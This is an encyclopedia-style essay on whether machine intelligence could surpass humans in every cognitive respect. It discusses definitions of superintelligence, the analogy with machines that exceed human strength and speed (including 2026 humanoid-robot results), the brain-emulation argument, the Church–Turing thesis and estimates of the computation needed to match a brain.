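# Whether machine intelligence can surpass human cognitive capacities in every respect

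## What it would mean to surpass humans in every respect

Whether machines could exceed humans at every mental ability is a question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI) that is about as old as the computer. Machines have long outdone people at arithmetic. The dispute is over whether something in physics, the theory of computation or the structure of thought permanently prevents any machine from attaining certain other abilities, such as scientific imagination or practical wisdom. The question is about possibility, so someone who thinks a machine could surpass humans in every respect can still hold that nobody will build one for centuries, or ever.

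The idea of artificial superintelligence dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing remarked that a machine able to think "might think more intelligently than we do" (quoted in Wilks, 2019). The research field started from a different idea. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) outlined a two-month study by ten researchers, based on the conjecture that people could describe learning, and "any other feature of intelligence", precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This conjecture covers every feature of intelligence, but it is about matching people rather than surpassing them, since a machine that simulated each feature exactly would be no better than the person it copied.

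In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This argument requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, which is much less than the definition demands. Good thought that the machine might also write fine prose and poetry at high speed, but the explosion does not depend on that.

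Later definitions are hedged. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he named social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. In the better-known version, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he "tentatively" defines it as any intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

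A machine that was worse than people at telling jokes could still be a superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition includes the words "virtually all". It could not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, because Good's definition excludes any machine that a clever person can still beat at even one intellectual activity. Both definitions also require a large margin, since Good wrote "far" and Bostrom "greatly", but surpassing humans "in every respect" does not. A machine that was only slightly better than the best person at everything would therefore surpass humans in every respect without being ultraintelligent or a superintelligence.

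Political texts define "superintelligence" in different ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition in October 2025, concerns systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the US legislators Sanders and Casar of their September 2026 bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". That wording covers a system that only equals people at many tasks and does badly at the rest. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) shortens this part of the definition to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", omitting both "match" and "broad range". Two people using different definitions can therefore disagree about whether superintelligence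 is possible even if they agree about what machines could do.

### A machine for each capacity, or one machine for all

A capacity here is a mental ability that observers can compare between systems, at least in part. Arithmetic, persuasion and recognising faces are examples. This is close to the philosopher David Chalmers's notion of "cognitive capacities". *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) uses that notion to restate Good's argument without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity that systems have more or less of.

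Put in terms of capacities, the sentence "machines can surpass humans in every respect" has two readings:

- The class claim: for every human cognitive capacity, there can be some machine that exceeds humans at it.
- The single-machine claim: there can be one machine that exceeds humans at every cognitive capacity.

The class claim is that for every capacity, there is a possible machine that surpasses humans in it. The single-machine claim is that there is a possible machine that surpasses humans in every capacity. The single-machine claim implies the class claim, because that one machine would be an example for each capacity. The class claim does not imply the single-machine claim, because it could be true with a different machine for each capacity, just as every lock can have a key without one key opening them all.

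The class claim can be true while the single-machine claim is false, as a toy case shows. Suppose there are only two capacities, recalling facts and reading faces, that the best humans score 6 on each, and that every possible machine has 10 points to divide between them. A machine with 8 points on recall and 2 on faces beats people at recall, and a machine with the reverse scores beats them at faces, so the class claim is true. But a single machine would need more than 12 points to beat people at both, so the single-machine claim is false. If machines had 14 points, one with 7 on each would make both claims true. We cannot determine by logic alone how many points real machines have, or whether real capacities compete for a common stock at all.

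The Dartmouth conjecture most naturally means that for each feature of intelligence, some machine could simulate it, which is close to the class claim. Good and Bostrom were clearly describing a single machine or intellect. Neither claim captures the "quality superintelligence" described in *Superintelligence*. As the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises it, such a system can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, but is not necessarily better or faster at the things people can do. It might therefore be enormously powerful and still do worse than a schoolchild at some tasks.

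### Better than whom, at what, and in which sense of "can"

People differ in ability, so comparing machines with "humans" requires choosing which humans to compare them with. Müller and Bostrom, who surveyed AI researchers and philosophers in 2012 and 2013, first asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Later in the survey, Müller and Bostrom asked about machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Chalmers distinguishes machines at least as intelligent as an average human, machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

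The strongest chess player and the most skilful negotiator are different people, so a machine that exceeds the best human at each capacity exceeds a combination of abilities that no single person has had. This is what "exceeds humans" usually means in the strong definitions, and it is already a much higher bar than outperforming any one person at everything.

Surpassing humanity working together is a still higher standard. Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and they perform worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. But a group is at least as hard to surpass as its best member, since it can always have that member do the task.

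Tools raise a similar difficulty. Good expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, people and machines working closely together would do the best intellectual work. If a mathematician with a computer counts as human, the standard machines must surpass rises whenever computers improve. Chalmers avoids this problem by fixing the baseline at current human standards and counting people with brain implants or technologically extended minds as artificial.

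The comparison can concern performance or inner experience. In 1950 Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. It is not obvious what a machine would have to do to enjoy strawberries better than a person does. Bostrom's 1998 definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious. Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs. He does so because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they felt anything. On this reading, a machine can surpass people at consoling the bereaved if its words console them better. Someone who thinks real consolation requires fellow feeling is making a separate claim about experience, which could be false even if the claim about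 performance is true.

The word "can" is also ambiguous. A machine is possible in principle if no law of nature or logic rules it out. It is achievable in practice if people could get the knowledge, materials and money to build it. It is to be expected if someone will probably build it. Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to his conclusions to separate what is achievable from what is to be expected. Defeaters are whatever stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, lack of inclination or active prevention. The bill from Sanders and Casar is an attempt at active prevention, and its success would not change what is possible in principle.

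Opinion polls tend to mix these senses. In 2006 the organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Dartmouth asked participants for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 50 of the 123 who answered, or 41 per cent, chose "never", and another 50 chose "more than 50 years". Respondents could have chosen "never" because they thought it was impossible or because they thought people would give up. The scope of the question matters too. Müller and Bostrom's own survey asked about machines that could do most professions at least as well as a typical human, and only 7 of 170 respondents said that the probability would never reach one half. The surveys polled different people some years apart, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the wording, but it is much easier to doubt that machines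 will match "every aspect" of human intelligence than that they will manage "most professions".

### Programs, simulations and trained networks

The argument that machines can match and exceed people rests on a few ideas about computation. One is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite list of rules. For a given state and symbol, each rule specifies which symbol to write, which direction to move one square, and which state to enter next.

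A machine can add one to a binary number by starting at the rightmost digit and following two rules. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it produces 1100 (twelve), although neither rule refers to addition.

The rules for any Turing machine can be written on a tape as a string of symbols. A universal Turing machine reads that string and simulates the described machine step by step. So one machine with fixed rules can do the work of any other Turing machine, given the right string, which is its program. Ordinary computers are universal in this way, apart from their limited memory. McCarthy and colleagues relied on the same idea when they wrote that if a machine can do a job, a programmer can make an automatic calculator simulate that machine. They acknowledged that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and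 have too little memory for many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was that people did not know how to write programs that made full use of the computers they had.

To simulate a system is to compute its next state from a description of its present state and how it changes, as weather forecasters do with the atmosphere. A simulation can be as coarse as its makers like, but an emulation of a brain, in the sense Chalmers adopts, follows the brain's internal processes in enough detail to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour. A program that gives humanlike answers through different internal processes is not an emulation. Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron.

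Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind present-day chatbots and many AI agents, take such a route. An LLM is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. The developers feed in a stretch of text, and the network outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A training program then computes a penalty, usually minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. In base-2 logarithms, the penalty is 2 for a probability of one quarter, 1 for one half, and 0 for certainty. The training program works out which way to change each weight to lower the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats the process on more text, over trillions of tokens.

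After that, developers usually train the network further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. The programmers write the procedure that adjusts the weights, not rules for translating French or finding a bug. The finished network is still a program that a universal machine can run. In 1965, Good had guessed at something similar, an artificial neural network that would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, with an instructor teaching it much as one teaches a child.

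### The steps of the case for "yes"

Writers who think that machines can surpass people in every respect rely, more or less openly, on a chain of five steps.

1. The brain is a physical system. Like other organs, it consists of parts that obey laws and act on one another in lawful ways, and human mental performance comes from its working.

2. A computer can simulate physical systems of this kind. With enough memory and time, some program would therefore reproduce what a person does, closely enough to have every human capacity so far as capacities show in performance. Chalmers's emulation argument is a compact version of these first two steps.

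3. People can find a suitable program. That such a program exists among all possible programs is one thing, and getting hold of it is another. The candidate methods include copying a brain, writing the program by hand, training a network, and imitating evolution by varying programs and selecting the best.

4. The human level is no ceiling. For each capacity, better performance than the best human's is possible, and machines can reach it. Good thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, then a machine at double the cost could be ultraintelligent. With this step the argument arrives at the class claim.

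5. One system can combine the advantages. Whatever makes one machine better than people at mathematics and another better at persuasion can be present in the same machine, without the gain in one capacity costing it the lead in another. The single-machine claim needs this step as well as the other four.

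## The analogy with machines that exceed human strength and speed

Engines had outdone human muscle long before computers existed, and some people who expect machines to outdo human thought point to this as a precedent. It bears mainly on the fourth step of the case for "yes", that the human level is no ceiling. As an argument it runs as follows:

1. Human muscle evolved, and it turned out to be nowhere near the limit on force or speed.
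2. The human brain also evolved.
3. So the human brain is probably nowhere near the limit on thought.

The conclusion is only probable, because two organs can share an origin and differ in other ways. The argument still has some force, because the reason machines outperform muscle so easily also applies to the brain. Natural selection keeps whatever helps animals leave offspring, and it is limited to materials that cells can grow from food, whereas engineers can use steel and burn diesel. A brain must also grow from a single cell and run on food, so it would be a surprising coincidence if it were the best possible device for thinking.

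The argument does not require copying the brain, just as a steam engine does not copy muscle. For the same reason, it does not help determine whether a computer can simulate a brain, and it is not much help in finding the right program.

### Butler, Hinton and the physical record

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a June 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, contains an early, related argument. Butler compared the simple lever with the engines of the steamship Great Eastern and concluded that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants. He added that people were giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for them what intellect had done for humans. Over the ages, he wrote, people would become "the inferior race", and machines would keep them much as people keep horses and dogs. This argument relies on the pace of improvement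 rather than on a comparison between brain and muscle. It has an obvious gap, because machines could improve quickly and still level off below human ability.

Butler may not have been serious. The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. Butler later reworked the idea in the novel *Erewhon*, and in *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, a letter to Charles Darwin, he explained that he wrote the novel's chapter on machines to show how someone can defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity and distortion.

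AI researchers now make the comparison seriously. In October 2024, on the day he won a Nobel Prize in physics, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would be comparable with the Industrial Revolution, but that machines would exceed people in intellectual ability rather than physical strength.

Figures easily support the physical half of the comparison. The heaviest deadlifts on record are a little over 500 kilograms, while the largest cranes lift thousands of tonnes. Usain Bolt averaged about 38 kilometres per hour in his 100 metres world record of 9.58 seconds, a speed any family car can exceed. In 1989, physicists at IBM used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange single xenon atoms into the company's initials, a task too precise for any human hand.

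### Kelly's reversal

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, drew the opposite lesson from the same facts in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He grants that machines as a class can beat an individual person at running, lifting and precise cutting, but notes that after two hundred years of industry there is still "no one machine that can beat an average human in everything". He argues that artificial systems will likewise exceed people in many dimensions of thought, but that no single system will do everything better.

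Kelly thus accepts something close to the class claim for physical abilities, but he argues against the single-machine claim. He argues that no machine beats even an average person in every physical ability, let alone a combination of the best athletes and craftsmen.

In 2017 the analogy mostly compared people with single-purpose machines such as cranes and lathes. Humanoid robots are a fairer test, because several companies now want one machine to do general physical work.

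Humanoid robots have become fast runners in about a year. Twenty-one of them started a Beijing half-marathon in 2025 and only six finished, according to Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that all six took more than two and a half hours and that operators guided them throughout. In April 2026 a robot called Flash, navigating on its own, finished a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds.

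Sprinting improved just as abruptly. According to Popa's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (2026), the robot that won the 400 metres at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in 2025 took 88 seconds, about twice the human record of 43. At the second Games, in August 2026, Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, ran the distance in 38.15 seconds. People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) also credits it with 8.64 seconds for the 100 metres, 2 minutes 21.64 seconds for the 1,500 metres and 3.4 metres in the standing high jump. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that robots beat the men's world records in all four events, though under robot-specific conditions. One design therefore outdoes the best human specialists in sprinting, middle-distance running and high jumping, a combination no human athlete has achieved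 at that level.

A robot can run fast without being able to stop safely. The day before the 8.64-second run, a robot that had finished in 8.86 seconds hit the padded barrier at the end of the track and fell. In ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), the roboticist Dennis Hong calls the speed a significant milestone, but says a harder question is whether robots can stop safely, recognise unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

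Robots are much worse with their hands. *HandsOn* (2026) compares ten control systems on simulated tasks. The best success rates were 76 per cent for opening a latched door, 5 per cent for hammering a nail and 1 per cent for connecting a charger to a cable. General-purpose AI models also struggle to control a body. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), OpenAI's Astra succeeded in 76 of 182 manipulation assignments and Anthropic's Fable in 45. In another test, which involved finding a target and sitting down on it, Astra found the target in six episodes. In five of those it came within 20 centimetres and tried to sit, but it never succeeded.

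Housework needs hands, legs and eyes together. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the robot maker Figure tried its humanoid in 30 rented homes it had never entered before, and the robot completed its chores 56 per cent of the time. The chores were putting away 13 to 15 toys, making a bed and folding towels. Figure had already trained the robot on these three chores in other places, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (腾讯科技). A half-finished job earned no credit, and the robot failed automatically if a person had to step in for safety. Most adults would need about a minute to fold four towels, but the robot took more than five minutes in Figure's demonstration video, according to *Figure新模型来了* (智东西, 2026).

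*China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes another household robot, the SeeLight S1, which served bread and reheated chicken in under eight minutes in a model apartment. But the roboticist Wai-keung Fung writes in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot can yet reliably do all the laundry, from carrying the basket to sorting, hanging, folding and ironing.

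Kelly's observation therefore still held in late 2026. If doing a family's laundry counts as a physical ability, he even overstated what machines could do, because all machines taken together did not yet beat people at every physical ability.

Fung explains this by pointing out that a running track is predictable, whereas a shirt may be inside out or tangled in a towel and changes shape when picked up, so the robot has to notice and adapt. Figure's experiment also suggests that much of the difficulty lies in control rather than in motors and joints. The company compared two versions of its control program on the same robot with the same task data. The version first trained on a large stock of recorded human activity succeeded 56 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the version without that training.

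This weakens both uses of the analogy. Machines first surpassed human bodies at the tasks that need the least intelligence, such as pulling, lifting and going fast in a straight line. Someone who argues from cranes to minds therefore relies on the physical tasks that least resemble thinking. But if robots fail at housework largely because their programs are not good enough yet, Kelly cannot treat that failure as independent evidence about what programs will never do.

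### Where muscle and thought differ

Force and speed are measured in the same units for people and machines, so nobody disputes that a crane is stronger than a weightlifter. Kelly denies that intelligence has any such single measure. If he is right, it is unclear what it would mean for machines to become more intelligent than people in the way they became stronger.

The class claim partly avoids this problem because it compares one capacity at a time. Many capacities have a usable score, such as games won or problems solved. For others, such as tact, people's judgement is almost the only measure, so the comparison with lifting is weakest there. Even with agreed units, people can dispute whether a comparison is fair. For example, Popa notes that the phone maker Honor lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres before the 2026 Games, an option Bolt did not have.

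Kelly's reversal has its own weakness, because a crane's abilities depend on its shape, and someone would have to take it apart to turn it into a car. A universal machine can switch from playing chess to translating a letter just by loading another program. One program can also call another, as LLM-based agents do when they use a calculator or a chess engine. So if the machines that beat people at each capacity were all programs, a single computer with enough storage could hold them all.

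That would not quite establish the single-machine claim. Something has to choose which program to run at least as well as a person chooses how to approach a problem. Many tasks are also hard to divide. A negotiator follows the figures, reads the other side's mood and chooses words at the same time, and a collection of separate expert programs might do worse than a person who is merely good at all three. Kelly thinks that minds are subject to the same trade-offs as anything else people engineer, and that a system built to do everything will therefore not be the best at anything.

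Robots fall somewhere between cranes and computers in generality. According to an article in The Conversation, a physical skill has to be adapted to each robot's body, unlike an app that runs on any machine. A fixed arm can reach across a table, but a humanoid making the same movement may have to shift its hips and feet to stay upright. Some knowledge carries over, such as what a well-folded shirt looks like. The Open X-Embodiment project has pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot in the hope that they can learn from one another. Still, the need to fit each skill to a particular body is one reason no machine does every physical task, and it does not apply to a program for proving theorems.

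A long list of component skills does not guarantee that people will keep the lead in at least one of them. The computer scientist Ed Felten illustrates this with baseball in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, accurate hitting and several other skills, and every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them.

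Flight is perhaps the closest physical parallel to the question about minds, because it too is a set of abilities that evolution produced first. Engineers built flying machines without copying birds. Kelly calls a propeller on a fixed wing "alien flying", since nothing in nature flies that way. An airliner carries hundreds of people at more than 800 kilometres per hour, far beyond the speed and load of any bird, but it cannot land on a twig or turn in its own length to catch an insect. Small drones can perform some of these manoeuvres, but they cannot carry hundreds of people.

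People say that aeroplanes outfly birds because speed and load are what they wanted from flying, but no aeroplane has surpassed a swallow in every respect. Machine intelligence could develop in the same way, with systems far ahead of people at the work customers pay for and behind them at things nobody bothers to improve. This could happen even if it were possible to build a machine that was better at everything.

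The analogy gives the class claim some support, because it removes one reason for thinking that the brain cannot be surpassed. Muscle turned out to be far from the limit of what is possible, so anyone who believes that the brain is at the limit needs to explain the difference. But the support is weak, since it comes from a different kind of organ and mostly from tasks that take little thought. The single-machine claim remains open. No machine beats people at every physical task, but until recently few engineers had tried to build one, and the physical constraints that keep a crane from also being a car do not keep a computer from running more than one program.

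## Whether a brain can be simulated

A more direct argument than the comparison with muscle starts from the brain itself. This is the emulation argument, which Chalmers sets out in four lines:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI.

Chalmers expects brain emulation to produce AI within centuries, where "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. His argument supports only AI that matches human intelligence, and he does not think that increasingly exact emulation would by itself produce anything more intelligent.

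### Who denies each premise

Some people deny that the brain is a machine. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued this in 1961 from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof. Dualists in the tradition of Descartes hold that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. If they are right, a simulation of the physical parts would miss something that affects behaviour. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this strong form of it. Even if consciousness helps to produce behaviour, he sees little reason to think its role is impossible to emulate, though he does not consider the question entirely settled.

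Other critics accept that the brain is a mechanism but deny that a computer could emulate it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that the brain does not work by applying rules to symbols, as the AI programs of the time did. Chalmers replies that it could still be another kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units. Ordinary computers simulate such networks whenever they run an LLM. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm, and therefore no conventional computer, can reproduce. Chalmers points out that even if Penrose is right, engineers might still build an artificial system that used the same processes.

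The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block grant that people might emulate a brain, but deny that the emulation would therefore have a mind. A simulation doesn't always have the effects of the real thing; a simulated rainstorm, for example, makes nobody wet. This objection matters less for performance, because a simulated calculation gives the same answer as a real one.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that people can emulate the brain. Chalmers derives it from two others: that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating a machine's microphysical processes closely enough emulates the machine. Mathematicians in the 1930s established a different claim, which several writers have mistaken for the one about microphysics.

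### A thesis about procedures and a principle about physics

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing wanted to know what such a person could calculate with pencil, paper and unlimited time by following fixed instructions that require no insight. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person can calculate this way. The evidence for this is very strong, because mathematicians have defined "mechanical procedure" in many different ways and every definition has produced the same set of calculations.

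Searle, a critic of machine minds, thought it "follows trivially" from the Church-Turing thesis that a digital computer can simulate the brain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Jack Copeland replies that the thesis does not imply this. Church and Turing argued about clerks following instructions, and nobody has shown that a brain, or a thunderstorm, works that way. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, likewise concludes that the leading arguments from the thesis to a computational theory of mind are unsound. He regards that theory as an empirical hypothesis that needs support from evidence about brains.

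Copeland illustrates the gap with an imaginary machine that takes one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on, so that it completes infinitely many steps within two seconds. Suppose it writes a 0, simulates a program, and changes the 0 to a 1 if that program stops. After two seconds the digit shows whether the program ever stops, which no Turing machine can determine for every program. The accelerating machine does not contradict the Church–Turing thesis, because no clerk could work that way. If such a machine is impossible, it is because of the laws of physics.

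In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch stated the missing physical claim, that "every finitely realizable physical system can be perfectly simulated" by an idealised universal computer that works "by finite means". This is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. To work by finite means, the computer must change only a finite part of itself at each step, and the change must depend only on a finite part and follow a finitely stated rule. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the original system, even statistically.

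Deutsch noted that his principle is stronger than the Church–Turing thesis requires, and that a Turing machine does not satisfy it in classical physics. A classical object such as a pendulum can be in any of a continuous range of positions, but the possible inputs on a tape can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so most positions have no exact description on any tape. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as physicists know, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It would do some tasks faster than a Turing machine but would not calculate any additional functions of whole numbers.

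He also accepted that the principle could be false. Like the conservation of energy, it is a general claim that physicists test indirectly, by checking whether well-confirmed theories are consistent with it. He saw no reason to assume in advance that nature is limited to what algorithms can compute, and he thought that even pocket calculators work only because the laws of physics happen to allow physical models of arithmetic.

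A more modest version replaces perfect simulation with simulation by a Turing machine to any chosen degree of accuracy. Copeland's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls it an open question whether this version is true. One possible counterexample comes from Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who showed in 1981 that waves obeying a standard equation can start from a computable state and develop in a way that no Turing machine can compute. Nobody knows whether that starting state can occur in nature. Another is a proposal to use gravity's slowing of time to let a computer run forever by its own clock while its user waits only a finite time.

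Difficulty in simulating something is weaker evidence than these examples, because the method may be at fault. Aaronson's *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?* discusses a well-known problem in representing certain particles on a computer's grid. The problem now looks technical, with technical solutions, though some people had taken it as a sign that physics is not computable.

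The emulation argument requires only that a computer can approximate the processes behind a person's abilities closely enough to preserve those abilities. The principle does not have to hold for every physical system. An exotic system that was impossible to simulate would matter here only if the brain worked in a similar way, and brains are warm and wet and do not operate under extreme conditions like those near a black hole.

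### Why an approximation could be enough

Neurons are noisy. When an electrical pulse reaches a synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another), the synapse often fails to release its chemical messenger. The channels that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane open and close partly at random, and heat keeps the neuron's molecules in constant motion. People can still do algebra from one day to the next, which would be impossible if the ability depended on the twentieth decimal place of a voltage. The processes behind it must therefore tolerate small disturbances. They should also tolerate errors in a simulation, provided that the errors are smaller than the noise and do not all push in the same direction.

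The brain's continuous quantities probably don't let it compute anything a Turing machine can't. In theory, the binary digits of a single real number could record, for every program, whether it ever stops. A system that could read that number exactly could solve a problem no Turing machine can. But reading it would take unlimited precision, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* finds no evidence that anyone can prepare or measure a physical quantity that exactly. The brain is unlikely to be an exception, because its membranes leak and its synapses are unreliable.

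Small errors can still grow. If the brain is chaotic, as the weather is, a simulation that starts with a slightly wrong voltage may soon follow a different train of thought from the original. It would then be useless for predicting what a particular person will say next week, but it could still have the same capacities, because these don't depend on one particular sequence of thoughts. Similarly, weather models produce realistic storms even though forecasters cannot say whether it will rain on a given day three months from now. The original brain's thoughts would also have taken a different course if a few molecules had moved differently, without making the person any worse at algebra.

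If some events in the brain are truly random, no program can predict them, but a simulation can draw its own random numbers with the same probabilities. Deutsch's definition of perfect simulation requires no more than this. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, defends only a modest thesis, which Copeland and Shagrir describe in *Physical Computability Theses* as being about physical systems that compute. An endless series of radioactive decays would almost certainly differ from the output of every Turing machine, but nobody can use it to solve a chosen problem.

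Physics also seems to limit how much detail there is to simulate. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that a region of radius R containing total energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits of information,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a sphere with the mass and volume of a human brain (1.5 kilograms and a radius of about 6.7 centimetres), counting the mass as energy, the limit comes to about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. Bekenstein derived his bound from theoretical work on black holes, and no experiment has come near to testing it on anything like a brain.

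If the bound holds, a brain has only finitely many distinguishable states. Over a finite life, with finitely many distinguishable inputs, it has finitely many possible histories. A table could in principle list every history, with the probability of each possible next state to any chosen number of decimal places. Any finite table fits on a Turing machine's tape, so some program would reproduce the brain's behaviour as closely as one liked, even if no general algorithm captured the laws that produce it.

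This result shows that such a table exists in the abstract, but it does little to show what people could build, because the table would need far more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. A usable simulation has to exploit regularities in how neurons work and ignore nearly all the microscopic detail. The noise argument gives some reason to expect this to work, but it does not show which details are safe to ignore.

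### Kelly's objection and the amount of computing required

Kelly objects that all universal computers are equivalent only if one ignores limits on time and memory. Real computers have limited amounts of both, and a late answer can be worthless. He infers that two very different platforms cannot be equivalent in real time, and that only tissue very similar to the brain's will produce very humanlike thought.

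His point about time is correct. Someone with a pencil could in principle emulate a brain by hand, but if one second of brain activity took 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, emulating that second at one operation per second would take over 30 million years. An emulation that slow would be useless for a task like negotiation. So whether a computer could have human capacities in any useful sense depends on how much computation the brain's work requires.

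*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt at an answer. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. He tried to estimate how many floating-point operations per second would be enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. A floating-point operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. The estimate need not be the minimum, because there may be more efficient ways to do the same tasks.

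Carlsmith's preferred method estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each receives a spike between once every ten seconds and once a second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to model the effect of each spike, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith finds this range plausible and thinks the reasons for going lower are stronger than the reasons for going higher.

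Another approach takes a part of the nervous system whose job machines can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up the computation the machine uses to cover the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this approach less weight because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and nobody knows everything the visual cortex does. He only briefly discusses a method based on how much information the brain's parts can send one another.

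The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit on the computation needed to match it. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith does not consider the step from erased bits to arithmetic operations conclusive, but he thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more operations than such limits allow.

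Overall, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. The million-fold gap reflects a disagreement among experts. Some start from simple neuron models that have had some success and want evidence that more detail matters, while others start from the cell's full biochemistry and want evidence that it is safe to simplify. Hormone-like signals, electric fields between neighbouring neurons and the brain's non-neuronal cells might all matter.

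When Carlsmith wrote, a V100 chip cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ at 16-bit precision, twice Carlsmith's central figure. About 50 B200s would reach the top of his preferred range, and around 450,000 would reach 10²¹.

Simulating a brain also requires memory. Storing one byte for each synapse would take between 100 and 1,000 terabytes, and a B200 has less than 0.2 terabytes of fast memory, so storage alone would require at least 500 chips. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who once simulated a model brain, could not store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths and had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists memory and the speed of connections between chips as the main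 hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains. Kelly is therefore right that the physical platform matters, since conventional chips separate memory from processing and the brain does not.

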